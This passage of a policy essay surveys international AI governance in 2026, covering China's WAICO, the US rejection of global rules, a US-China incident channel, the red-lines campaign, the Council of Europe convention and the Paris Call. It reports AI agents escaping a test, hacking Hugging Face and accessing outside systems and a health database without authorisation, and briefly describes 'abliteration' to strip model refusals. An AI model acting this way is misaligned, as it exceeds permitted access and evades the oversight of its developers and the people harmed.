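| Open-weight models | Models that anyone can download, run and adapt | Already available, though Beijing has reportedly considered export limits |
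| Training | 5,000 places for people from developing countries over five years | Announced by Xi in July 2026 |
| Regional centres | Cooperation centres with the African Union and ASEAN, the South-East Asian bloc | Announced by Xi in July 2026 |
| **Rules** | | |
| The UN's role | The UN as the main channel for AI governance | A long-standing position, shared by the BRICS group of emerging economies |
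| Technical standards | Common standards through WAICO | A function of WAICO, which is not yet running |
| Trade restrictions | Opposition to "overstretching the national security concept" in AI | A line in Xi's speech, aimed at measures such as export controls |

The models are the most substantial item. A ministry can download one today without signing anything. Malaysia, for example, has a system that runs DeepSeek's open-source models on Chinese chips, according to Yao. The training is modest by comparison, since each of WAICO's other 37 founding members would get about 27 places a year if they shared all 5,000 equally. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise suggested that China had built more capacity abroad by releasing models than through diplomatic commitments.

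American policy has helped China's sales pitch. In June 2026 the United States abruptly imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which disrupted foreign companies and governments that relied on them. *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026), a report for the news site Semafor, describes the UN's AI for Good summit that followed in Geneva, in the same week as the Global Dialogue. A large Chinese delegation there told ministers from Pakistan, Zambia and elsewhere how open-source models could help their economies.

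Many of the officials Capelouto met were wary of the offer. Chinese developers have not disclosed their training data, and studies have found that their models follow Beijing's line on sensitive subjects. Cameroon's IT agency was testing a small model for civil servants on an IBM mainframe. Nkundwe Mwasaga, the head of Tanzania's ICT commission, said "America leads the pack". He was developing a national model that local start-ups could build with either American or Chinese systems. Tanzania signed the WAICO agreement three days after the article appeared, so joining China's organisation evidently doesn't commit a country to Chinese technology.

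China's texts are much more general about rules. The Chinese government's *Contribution by China* (2025), a paper for a UN commission on science and technology, reproduces the country's Global AI Governance Initiative, in which China asks states to give development and security equal weight and to build open, fair and effective governance through dialogue. Few governments would object to these requests or have to change anything to comply.

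"Security" can also mean different things. Contacts close to China's regulators told Graylin that in practice they understood AI safety as security and control of information, with much less attention to catastrophic misuse or loss of control. Safety standards written by WAICO on that basis might cover politically sensitive output before pathogens. But there are signs of a wider view. Triolo reports in the same collection that a leading AI safety researcher joked that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". Several people Graylin met in Shanghai volunteered support for an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the work of the UN's nuclear agency.

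### Can a universal body act in time?

Critics of the UN usually complain that its 193 member governments agree slowly, and only on vague language. Some participants in Tanner and colleagues' discussion found the Geneva meeting abstract. They also doubted that September's General Assembly would produce anything substantive unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems, such as responding to incidents involving open-weight models.

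Defenders reply that the Dialogue of Dialogues would let smaller groups move first and bring the results to the UN, so the slowest government would not hold up everyone else. They add that the UN does not have to write the rules itself. One participant compared its most plausible role to conducting an orchestra of existing bodies. That role is sensible, but much smaller than the global governance system Guterres called for. Defenders also concede a good deal to the summits' founders, who thought small groups should go first.

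The UN also has little influence over the companies that build frontier models. In June 2026 the heads of AI companies had lunch with the G7's leaders at Évian. Capelouto reports that the leaders of the American frontier labs did not attend AI for Good three weeks later, though Microsoft, Google and Meta sent strong delegations. The organisers have tried to address this with a new AI for Good Global Commission, which brings executives from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia together with heads of state from countries such as Rwanda and Estonia. The commission gives smaller countries access to the companies but no authority over them.

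Chatham House accepts that the UN process cannot bind the United States or China, but argues that other countries can still strengthen their position by coordinating. This seems right for purchasing. If 60 health ministries asked for the same safety documents before buying a model, a developer would have a commercial reason to supply them. Such coordination would do little about a dangerous model that the developer used only internally.

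### Who would control WAICO?

A US State Department spokesperson told Capelouto that China's AI diplomacy begins with promises of partnership and leads to dependence on Chinese infrastructure and "substandard Chinese technical standards". The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026), an American commentary, says that China put "World" in the organisation's name and left out the United States. That criticism is unfair, since China invited everyone to join. The spokesperson's claim has some precedent, since Chinese firms have already helped to shape UN standards on facial recognition and surveillance, which many developing countries then adopted.

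In Capelouto's other example, by contrast, Beijing led the drafting of new UN rules on automated driving, and all the major car-making powers supported them. Rival governments can evidently accept rules that China helped to write if they also take part in the process.

Other critics think WAICO is too weak to worry about. Speakers in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise called it "more of an optics exercise" and said it had few African participants. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the fact that ten of the original 29 countries were African, but the broader doubt is reasonable until WAICO has a work programme. The two criticisms can both be right at different times, because an organisation that does little at first may later become the place where dozens of countries settle their technical standards.

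How much control China has over WAICO will depend on how the Council votes, who pays for the Secretariat and whom the Secretariat hires. Graylin thinks that China intends WAICO to rival the UN process, but that it offers much the same things as the proposed UN fund, mainly training and access to computing power and data. He recommends that Western governments seek observer status and help with evaluation standards. He thinks a boycott would leave China in charge of the subject that most developing countries care about.

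### Another forum among many

China's own diplomacy makes the charge that WAICO duplicates other bodies awkward to answer. The BRICS leaders, including China's, declared that the UN should remain central to AI governance and rejected fragmented and duplicate structures. China then founded WAICO as a separate organisation, and fellow BRICS members Brazil, Indonesia and Russia were among the first signatories. WAICO also resembles the OECD's Global Partnership on AI, and SESEC calls it a counterpart aimed at developing countries.

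Chinese officials present WAICO as a practical complement to the UN. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, describes it as a response to the Global South's call to bridge the digital divide. The UN's fund is still a proposal, so another body could usefully pay for training, but a second set of standards can cancel the benefit of the first.

Some governments have joined more than one of these groups. Brazil and Serbia belong to both WAICO and the Global Partnership. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, in June 2026, and three weeks later sent its deputy prime minister to Shanghai to sign the WAICO agreement.

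## The case against global AI governance: the position of the United States

The Trump administration believes that each government should make its own rules for AI and that no international body should make rules for all of them. It therefore opposes the global governance system that Guterres has called for. It still attends most of the forums, and in September 2026 it secured a statement on AI from the G20's ministers and an agreement with China on AI incidents.

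### The argument from Paris to the Security Council

Vice President Vance made the case first, at the Paris summit in February 2025, where the United States refused to sign the declaration. He argued that heavy regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also said that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether they would protect the public or the company. A year later, Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, described the speech as an attempt to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity".

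Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, has made most of the later statements. In September 2025 he told a UN debate that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance" of AI, Axios (2025) reported. He also called existential risk an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he defended the policy in New Delhi by saying AI could not lead to a brighter future if it were subject to "bureaucracies and centralised control".

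Kratsios returned to the Security Council on 23 September 2026 for a meeting on frontier AI that France had called. France argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in cyber attacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, which would make it a matter for the Council. Kratsios replied that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reported. This was milder than his statement a year earlier, since he accepted dialogue as long as it did not turn into rule-making.

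At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump called AI "almost completely good" with "some bad elements" and said his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

### The premises

The administration's central premise is that common rules slow innovation. Once dozens of governments have agreed on a rule, they will struggle to correct it, and AI may have changed by the time they do. If countries regulate separately, one country's mistake does less damage and the others can learn from it. This is a good argument against a binding global code, but a much weaker one against the non-binding texts that AI forums usually produce.

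Vance's point about dominant companies depends on the cost of compliance. A start-up with ten staff probably cannot employ a team to document its models, as a large developer can. But agreements on frontier AI apply to only a few developers, nearly all of them large or very well funded, so his point is stronger against detailed rules for every AI system than against these agreements.

Trump has also warned that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China. That would be a danger if American companies obeyed a rule and Chinese companies did not. That risk is a reason to include China in any agreement and check that it complies. It justifies refusing an agreement only if checking is impossible.

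The last premise concerns accountability, since voters can remove a government that regulates AI badly but cannot vote out UN officials. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presents the rejection of global governance as part of pursuing "real AI sovereignty", and offers American technology to help partners achieve it. Yet a country can lose control over its AI to a supplier's government as well as to an international body. Foreign governments had no vote on the export controls that Washington placed on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026.

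### What earlier administrations supported

The United States joined the OECD AI Principles in May 2019, during Trump's first term. The principles let each government decide how to apply them, so joining was compatible with most of what his officials argue now.

The Biden administration went much further. At the time of the Bletchley Park summit, Vice President Harris said in a speech quoted by the AI Now Institute that existential threats from AI "demand global action". The United States endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, joined the smaller group that discussed testing and set up its own safety institute. It also led the work on the first General Assembly resolution on AI and convened a Security Council meeting on the subject. In *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, the British diplomat Kariuki thanked Secretary of State Antony Blinken for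 the meeting and praised American "international leadership" on AI governance.

The US position has changed most in how officials talk about severe risks. Harris described them as profound, while Kratsios called concern about them an ideology. The position on voluntary principles has changed less than the administration's language suggests.

### The G20 ministers' statement

The United States hosted the G20 in 2026, which gave it the chance to write its own text. Innovation ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and the G20 (2026) published their consensus statement on 2 September. The ministers urged each country to write its own policies and "preserve national sovereignty" over new technologies, but allowed for international talks. Kratsios took much the same position at the Security Council three weeks later.

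The statement includes the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies, which cover the stages from research to use. Under these principles, governments should invest in basic research and remove bottlenecks, help companies test products in real conditions and bring them to market, and apply existing sector-specific rules where appropriate. Any new regulation should focus on problems that existing frameworks cannot address. Ministers only "aim to" build national policies informed by the principles, and they set no deadline.

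All G20 members, including China, Russia and the Europeans, backed the principles, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). This was a diplomatic success for Washington. IANS (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told reporters that countries sometimes stay out of a consensus "to make a point", but none did this time.

But the other governments did not have to give up much. TechRepublic describes the principles as favouring rules on demonstrated harms over hypothetical risks, but the statement contains no such phrase. Ministers endorsed "risk-based approaches" where appropriate. Such approaches can cover harms that have not yet happened, so a European minister could sign without rejecting the AI Act. On copyright, ministers mentioned both the need for a creator's prior consent and the exceptions to it, and left the decision to each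 country. They also acknowledged the G20 AI Principles of 2019.

The ministers affirmed that consumers would choose the best models "through free market competition". They wrote nothing about frontier models, loss of control or AI incidents. Competition can reward a model that gives accurate answers, because the customer notices, but it does much less for the victim of a cyber attack carried out with the help of someone else's model.

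The Washington Examiner presented the statement as the start of a response to WAICO, China's new AI organisation. The statement is a weak rival to WAICO, because China also agreed to it and it set up no permanent body. Its main follow-up is a voluntary AI Prosperity Compact, under which governments will work with companies and universities on skills.

### Évian and access to American models

The G7's leaders met at Évian in France from 15 to 17 June 2026. In an unprecedented step, France invited the heads of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral, to a working lunch with the leaders. Tanner and colleagues report that the discussions on AI centred on supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents.

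The G7 leaders adopted nine declarations. In the one most relevant to AI, they called for a safer digital space for children, with chatbots that adjust their language to a child's age and joint action against AI-generated images of abuse. They also favoured moving from isolated national regulations to a harmonised framework among advanced economies. Because the G7 works by consensus, the United States accepted common rules, at least as an aim, on a subject where such rules are popular with Americans.

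The leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima process, the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, although officials had updated its reporting system only a month earlier. Tanner and colleagues do not say who wanted it left out. The omission is consistent with Washington's preference for practical cooperation over codes of conduct, but it does not prove that Washington insisted on it.

Access to American models had become urgent for allies that month because of the controls on Mythos and Fable. The account by Tanner and colleagues records no promise on access from the summit. Cameron Kerry, who co-wrote the account, argued in July that the embargo "scorches its hopes to export American AI".

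### Exports as a form of governance

Spreading American AI abroad is central to American policy. According to CSIS, a July executive order on AI exports aims to get American "technologies, standards, and governance models" adopted worldwide. Kratsios also wants American AI to become the global benchmark and partners to build "sovereign AI ecosystems" on secure American infrastructure.

Klein, an official in Kratsios's office, told MeriTalk that exports could spread American rules. Companies that develop technology in the United States follow American regulations, which mostly apply to specific sectors or uses, and allies that buy the technology might then adopt similar standards. Klein added that the aim was not for other countries to copy the American system exactly.

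The administration wants other countries' rules to become more like its own. It expects this to happen through trade, where the United States has most of the advantages, rather than through negotiations in which every country has a say. A country can refuse to buy, but a small one with few alternatives has limited power to change the terms.

Pax Silica, the American-led partnership on supply chains, is the main diplomatic part of this effort. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. Ten more partners, including Germany, the Netherlands and the EU, joined at a second summit in Washington in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement on an AI Opportunity Partnership, which favours a pro-growth approach.

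In July the State Department followed up by inviting bids for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each, beginning with a pilot in Panama to speed shipments of chips and critical minerals through ports and customs. These projects are much more concrete than the G20 statement, though they have little to do with the safety of AI models.

### The talks with China

Trump and Xi Jinping met in May 2026 and launched a bilateral dialogue on AI at their second summit of the year, in Washington in September, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). In preparatory talks in New York, economic officials had discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats (Hürriyet Daily News, *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*).

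The two governments published short, slightly different accounts of what they had agreed. The table uses the wording in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

| Term | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | They agreed on "the establishment" of an AI Dialogue |
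| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | They agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | They agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for "AI incidents" |

The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence." The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese government kept to "AI" in its own text.

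These terms commit the two governments to talk and to set up a channel, but comparisons with the nuclear hotline are premature. The terms do not define an incident, require either side to report one or set a time limit for a warning. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

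Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a fuller account of American aims on 10 November. He expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and to use the channel to warn each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testing before release was also the main subject of the second day at Bletchley Park, a session China did not attend. The administration had earlier dismissed existential risk as an ideology, but it now planned to discuss some of the same precautions with its chief rival.

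After the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Later in the interview he described a narrower rule, that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes both versions. The narrower rule would leave room for an autonomous weapon in a small engagement. The Chinese foreign ministry's account records Xi's call to keep AI under human control but describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

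None of this slowed the competition. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American labs to keep their lead. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails that might cause the United States to lose its leadership.

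### Does Washington reject the forums or their content?

The American record since 2025 is more selective than the speeches suggest.

| Occasion | Main subject | American response |
|---|---|---|
| Paris summit, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Refused to sign |
| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | Access, growth and voluntary initiatives | Endorsed |
| G7 at Évian, June 2026 | Children's safety, supply chains, incidents | Joined the consensus |
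| UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | Global governance of AI | Sent a working-level official |
| G20 ministers, September 2026 | Innovation, adoption and skills | Hosted and led the text |
| Security Council, September 2026 | Severe risks from frontier AI | Warned against a "drift" to governance |
| Summit with China, September 2026 | AI incidents | Agreed to a dialogue and a channel |

The administration's position depends largely on what a text contains. It favors texts about growth and supply chains, and accepts safety measures that address a particular problem. It takes the same approach at home. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release, and expressly rules out compulsory licensing. The renamed American safety institute has agreements with five large developers to evaluate their models.

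Control also seems to matter to the United States, which sent its most senior people to meetings where it could write or block the text, and a junior delegation to the one forum where 193 states took part on equal terms. It has consistently objected to an international body with general authority over AI. No such body exists, so the administration is mostly opposing something that might develop later.

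Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, replied in September 2025 that regulation would stay in "sovereign jurisdictions", according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. If he is right, Washington is refusing to help with shared evidence and common definitions because it objects to a power that the UN neither has nor seeks.

The administration argues that voluntary commitments could "drift" toward global governance, and this argument is stronger than it first appears. Some participants at Bletchley Park thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law, and Stuart Russell hoped that the company promises in New Delhi would lead to binding agreements. Guterres openly wants a global governance system. A government that opposes such a system therefore has reason to be careful about voluntary commitments.

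However, the United States is unusually well protected against binding international rules. It can veto a binding Security Council decision, and it cannot join a treaty without its consent. A forum's text could still affect American companies indirectly if another government copies it into a law that they must obey to sell there. Boycotting the forum would not prevent that, but attending lets American officials try to change the text first, which is probably the best argument for what they did at Chapel Hill.

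### What a deal between two countries can do

Axios raised a more practical concern in 2025, that the United States might be outside any global agreement on how to respond if AI caused a disaster. The US agreement with China partly addresses this. It connects the two countries with most of the world's AI computing power, and two governments can agree faster than the 193 members of the United Nations. It also has a good chance of working where their interests overlap. For example, if an American AI agent escaped its developer's control and began attacking Chinese hospitals, the US government would want China to know quickly that this was an accident.

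The channel is less reliable when a warning could harm the government that sends it. Reporting an incident can reveal a model's capabilities or a weakness the other side could exploit. Because there is no duty to report and no agreed definition of an incident, either government can decide that an embarrassing case does not count.

The American agreement with China also leaves out other countries. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. The agreement would not have helped Australia learn of this sooner. The United States could make similar agreements with Australia and other countries, but connecting 20 governments in pairs would take 190 channels. If each pair chose its own definition of an incident, a developer might have to report the same event in one country and not in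 another.

The two approaches can be combined. Washington and Beijing could adopt a wider forum's definition of an incident and still keep their own channel for urgent warnings. That would require the United States to treat a shared definition as useful coordination and not as a step towards global governance. At Évian, it was at least willing to talk with its allies about sharing information on incidents.

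## The case for firmer obligations: treaties, red lines and the 2026 Paris Call

The Trump administration fears that international rules would slow American AI companies while Chinese ones carried on. Advocates of treaties worry about the same race, but they think voluntary texts fail exactly when rivals are racing and that only enforceable obligations will hold.

Suppose two companies both believe that a new model needs six more months of testing. If only one waits, it loses customers and investors to the other. So each releases early, even though each would prefer that both wait. A voluntary pledge barely changes this, because a company that breaks it gains as much as before and risks only some embarrassment. The governments that host the companies face a similar choice, with military advantage at stake as well as sales. An inspector who could detect an early release, and a fine larger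 than the profit from it, would give both companies a reason to wait.

This argument depends more on inspections and fines than on the legal form of the agreement. A binding treaty with neither would change little for the two companies.

### The campaign for red lines

The best-known demand for enforceable limits is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Maria Ressa, later a co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, announced it at the General Assembly in September 2025. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, organised it with The Future Society, a policy non-profit, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. More than 200 prominent people signed, including Nobel laureates and staff of leading AI companies. They urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

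The organisers want a future treaty to have three pillars. The first is a clear list of prohibitions. Their examples include letting AI control nuclear weapons and releasing systems that can copy themselves without permission, but they leave the final list to governments. The second is a way to verify compliance that outsiders can audit. The third is an independent body, set up by the states that join, to oversee the treaty.

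The signatories wanted the red lines to build on existing frameworks and companies' own pledges. In the Seoul pledges, each company had set its own limit on risk. The campaign would replace these with a common limit and give someone the power to check that companies comply.

Some red lines would be much easier to apply than others. A government decides whether to connect an AI system to its nuclear weapons, so it can comply with a ban by choosing not to. But if a developer's model copies itself onto other computers, it is probably an accident. A ban on the event would apply only after it had happened, so the treaty would have to specify precautions, such as how securely a company must isolate a model during tests. Negotiators would then face the same technical questions about thresholds and testing that the Seoul governments failed to settle.

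Governments will almost certainly miss the campaign's deadline. By early December 2026 they had reached no international agreement that lists forbidden AI capabilities and provides a way to enforce the bans. On 24 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to create a global AI safety framework within a year, according to Euronews' *Guterres presse les États de créer en un an un cadre mondial* (2026). Even if they meet his timetable, the framework may come about eleven months after the campaign's deadline.

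### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence already sets rules for AI, though it is not the treaty the campaigners want. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024 and aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

States that join must make sure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI consistently with these aims and uphold principles such as transparency, equality, privacy and accountability. A person whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to complain to a competent authority and get enough information to challenge the decision. Governments must also require up-to-date assessments of AI systems' risks. The closest the convention comes to red lines is requiring governments to consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban, but each state decides for itself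 which uses those are.

The exemptions cover much of what worries people about frontier AI. States need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, although these must still respect international law. National defence is outside its scope. Research and development are exempt until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each state must address the risks from private companies that are not acting for a public authority, but may choose whether to apply the convention's duties to them directly or take other measures.

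The convention legally binds the governments that join it, but gives other governments few new ways to make them comply. States report to a conference of the parties on what they have done, and the conference can make recommendations. States settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. Each state must have its own independent oversight, but the convention creates no international inspectors or fines.

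The United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU were among the first to sign the convention, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. The convention was not in force by late October 2026 because only the EU had ratified it. It needs four more ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, and then a wait of at least three months before it can enter into force. The United States signed under President Biden and is very unlikely to ratify under his successor. China and India did not take part in the drafting, so they cannot join until the convention is in force and its parties unanimously agree to invite them.

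### The July incident and the Call for Control

The events that revived interest in firmer rules began in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped during a test and hacked Hugging Face. Even if the Council of Europe convention had been in force, it would have suited the case poorly because it exempts research and development. The exemption has an exception for tests that threaten rights, which might have applied, but lawyers would have had to argue the point afterwards.

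By 10 September, both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their agents had accessed outside systems without authorisation, according to Helsinki Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic incidents fuel pressure for AI regulation* (2026). Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher who resigned that week, said the leading companies were moving too quickly towards systems that exceed human abilities. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic, publicly warned about the pace of development at about the same time.

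Warnings about AI prompted Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, to begin telephoning his counterparts abroad. He told the Norwegian news agency NTB that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) carried the interview on 16 September, five days before Støre and President Alexander Stubb of Finland published their joint appeal.

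The two leaders wrote the appeal for the opening of the UN General Assembly. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 leaders who had signed at the appeal's launch on 21 September. They came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The countries included Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kazakhstan, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

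The leaders wrote that AI systems had recently evaded the safeguards on tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They made separate requests of companies, governments and the UN:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
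- UN members should build on existing bodies and "explore creating an international institution". It would be able to set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crossed a capability threshold.

The last request comes close to the red-lines campaign's second and third pillars, and it is striking that 20 national governments signed it. The wording is still cautious. The leaders asked UN members only to explore creating the institution, and they named no thresholds. They also asked companies to develop "mandatory" testing, although only a government can force an unwilling company to test. Several of the signatories could have passed laws requiring such tests in their own countries without waiting for others.

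Stubb argued that countries could respond to AI by competing, cooperating or withdrawing, and that they should cooperate. Støre wanted frontier development to proceed at a pace that kept it under control, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The numbered requests do not address the pace of development.

That week, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on AI risk, welcomed the leaders' interest in pacing and coordination but asked for practical solutions (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). Four days later, *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement* (Brakel, 2026) called for limits on companies' use of AI to build better AI. An institution that governments are still exploring could not impose such limits soon.

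Most countries with large AI industries were missing. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. South Korea, which hosted the 2024 summit, had not signed either. France's absence stood out because Germany, Spain and the Netherlands had joined, but Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* cautioned against treating a missing signature as opposition. France's actions soon supported that caution, as it brought frontier AI to the Security Council two days after the appeal and issued its own declaration in November.

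### The Security Council's unusual powers

The Council had discussed AI before, but the meeting of 23 September 2026 dealt specifically with frontier models. In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle*, Puel (2026) called the episode unprecedented when introducing the French foreign minister's account of it.

People who want firmer obligations are interested in the Security Council because it can bind every UN member without each one ratifying a treaty. In 2004 it used this power in Resolution 1540, which required all states to pass and enforce laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. France argued in September that AI makes dangerous expertise easier to obtain, which concerns much the same threat. A similar resolution could, for instance, require every state with a frontier developer to make that developer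 test whether its models help people build such weapons.

However, each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, and Kratsios used the meeting to warn against any drift towards global governance. China might also object to a Council decision that put its developers under scrutiny. Some governments disliked Resolution 1540 because 15 states had in effect legislated for the rest. A resolution on AI would face the same complaint from developing countries that want universal rule-making at the UN.

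### The Paris Call of 9 November

President Macron invited governments, companies and researchers to the Élysée Palace on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on global problems. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), about 50 people, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft, took part in the discussions, many of them by video.

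The signatories made three main commitments. The table follows the full text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

| Commitment | What the signatories undertook | Where the wording leaves room |
|---|---|---|
| A common framework for evaluating models and managing risk | Work on shared standards and tests, especially for cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control; publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and a shared public repository | No deadline; no definition of "non-sensitive" |
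| Responsibility and accountability | Comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise; developers disclose known risks and build in ways to shut models down | Developers support outside evaluation "as appropriate" and in line with existing practice |
| Information sharing and early warning | Work towards common categories of incident and timely warnings; governments offer whistleblowers confidential channels | Signatories will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |

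The declaration's most specific promise is that developers will have fail-safe mechanisms for stopping models within their control, "including during training and internal use". The July agents were being tested, an activity that this non-binding text covers but the Council of Europe convention mostly exempts. Hugging Face and OpenAI both signed the declaration.

The phrase "within their control" also matters because once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can run a copy that the company cannot switch off. Users can also remove the model's safeguards, for example by "abliteration", altering the weights so that the model stops refusing dangerous requests. Developers acknowledged this risk in the Paris Call but made no specific promise to prevent it, because they also wanted to preserve the benefits of open models. Several signatories,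 including Mistral and Black Forest Labs, publish such models.

Governments recognised that laws should make clear who is liable for large-scale damage, including when the harm crosses a border. This could become one of the more useful parts of the text, because a developer that expected to pay for such damage would have a financial reason to test more carefully. Suppose an agent run by an American company attacks a French hospital's network and the hospital loses patient records. The hospital would need to know which court can hear its claim and what it has to prove, and the signatories did not answer either question.

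### Why the lists of signatories differ

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries on 9 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's list, published the next morning, added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Canadian page described the declaration as still open to new endorsements and "being updated", which explains most of the difference. Nine is therefore the better figure for 10 November.

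The company lists also differ. Canada named ten: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The Dutch list has all of these except Sakana AI. The omission is probably a clerical error, unless the company withdrew, because late endorsements would add names, not remove them. Canada also listed four civil society signatories, including LawZero, the safety organisation Yoshua Bengio founded, while the Dutch government listed none.

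In the French and Dutch versions, the participants want urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian version omits verification, which suggests that Canada published an earlier draft. The difference is small, but treaty advocates want verification most.

The United States did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Google's absence is a serious gap because it is one of the three companies with the strongest public models.

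A less obvious problem is that few governments appear to have backed both the Paris Call and the Call for Control. Of the 20 countries whose leaders signed the Call for Control at its launch in September, only five appear on the Dutch list for Paris: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Germany, Spain, Australia, Singapore and the others do not, and neither does the European Commission. They may have joined later or not been asked in time. Still, governments that wanted to show their concern about frontier AI had two overlapping texts to choose from within seven weeks, and most chose only one.

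### Does the Paris Call lack teeth?

CeSIA, which helped organise the red-lines campaign, criticised the Paris Call for lacking means of enforcement. The text largely supports this criticism. It sets no shared limits on risk, has no penalties and creates no body to check whether signatories keep their commitments. In the example of the two companies, either could sign the Paris Call, release its model early and face nothing worse than criticism.

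The promise of "strict compliance" with safety standards is the strongest language in the declaration, but its effect depends on what national authorities have done. The promise adds little in countries with demanding rules for frontier models, where companies already have to comply, or in countries that have no rules to comply with. It could matter in intermediate cases, where a national testing body has recognised a voluntary standard and a developer has to decide whether to follow it.

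Defenders of the Paris Call can reply that a willing coalition can move first. The companies that signed include OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents were responsible for the incidents that caused the alarm. If they and nine governments develop a common format for test results, other companies can adopt it later, and customers may begin to ask for it.

This defence is convincing for test formats and incident categories, but weaker for restraint that would put signatories at a competitive disadvantage. Suppose the signatories agreed to delay any model that failed a common test. Google and Meta could release their own models during the delay and gain an advantage over the coalition. The coalition would need its main competitors to join, or some way to penalise those that stayed out, before it could ask members for that kind of restraint.

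### Britain's Manchester Compact

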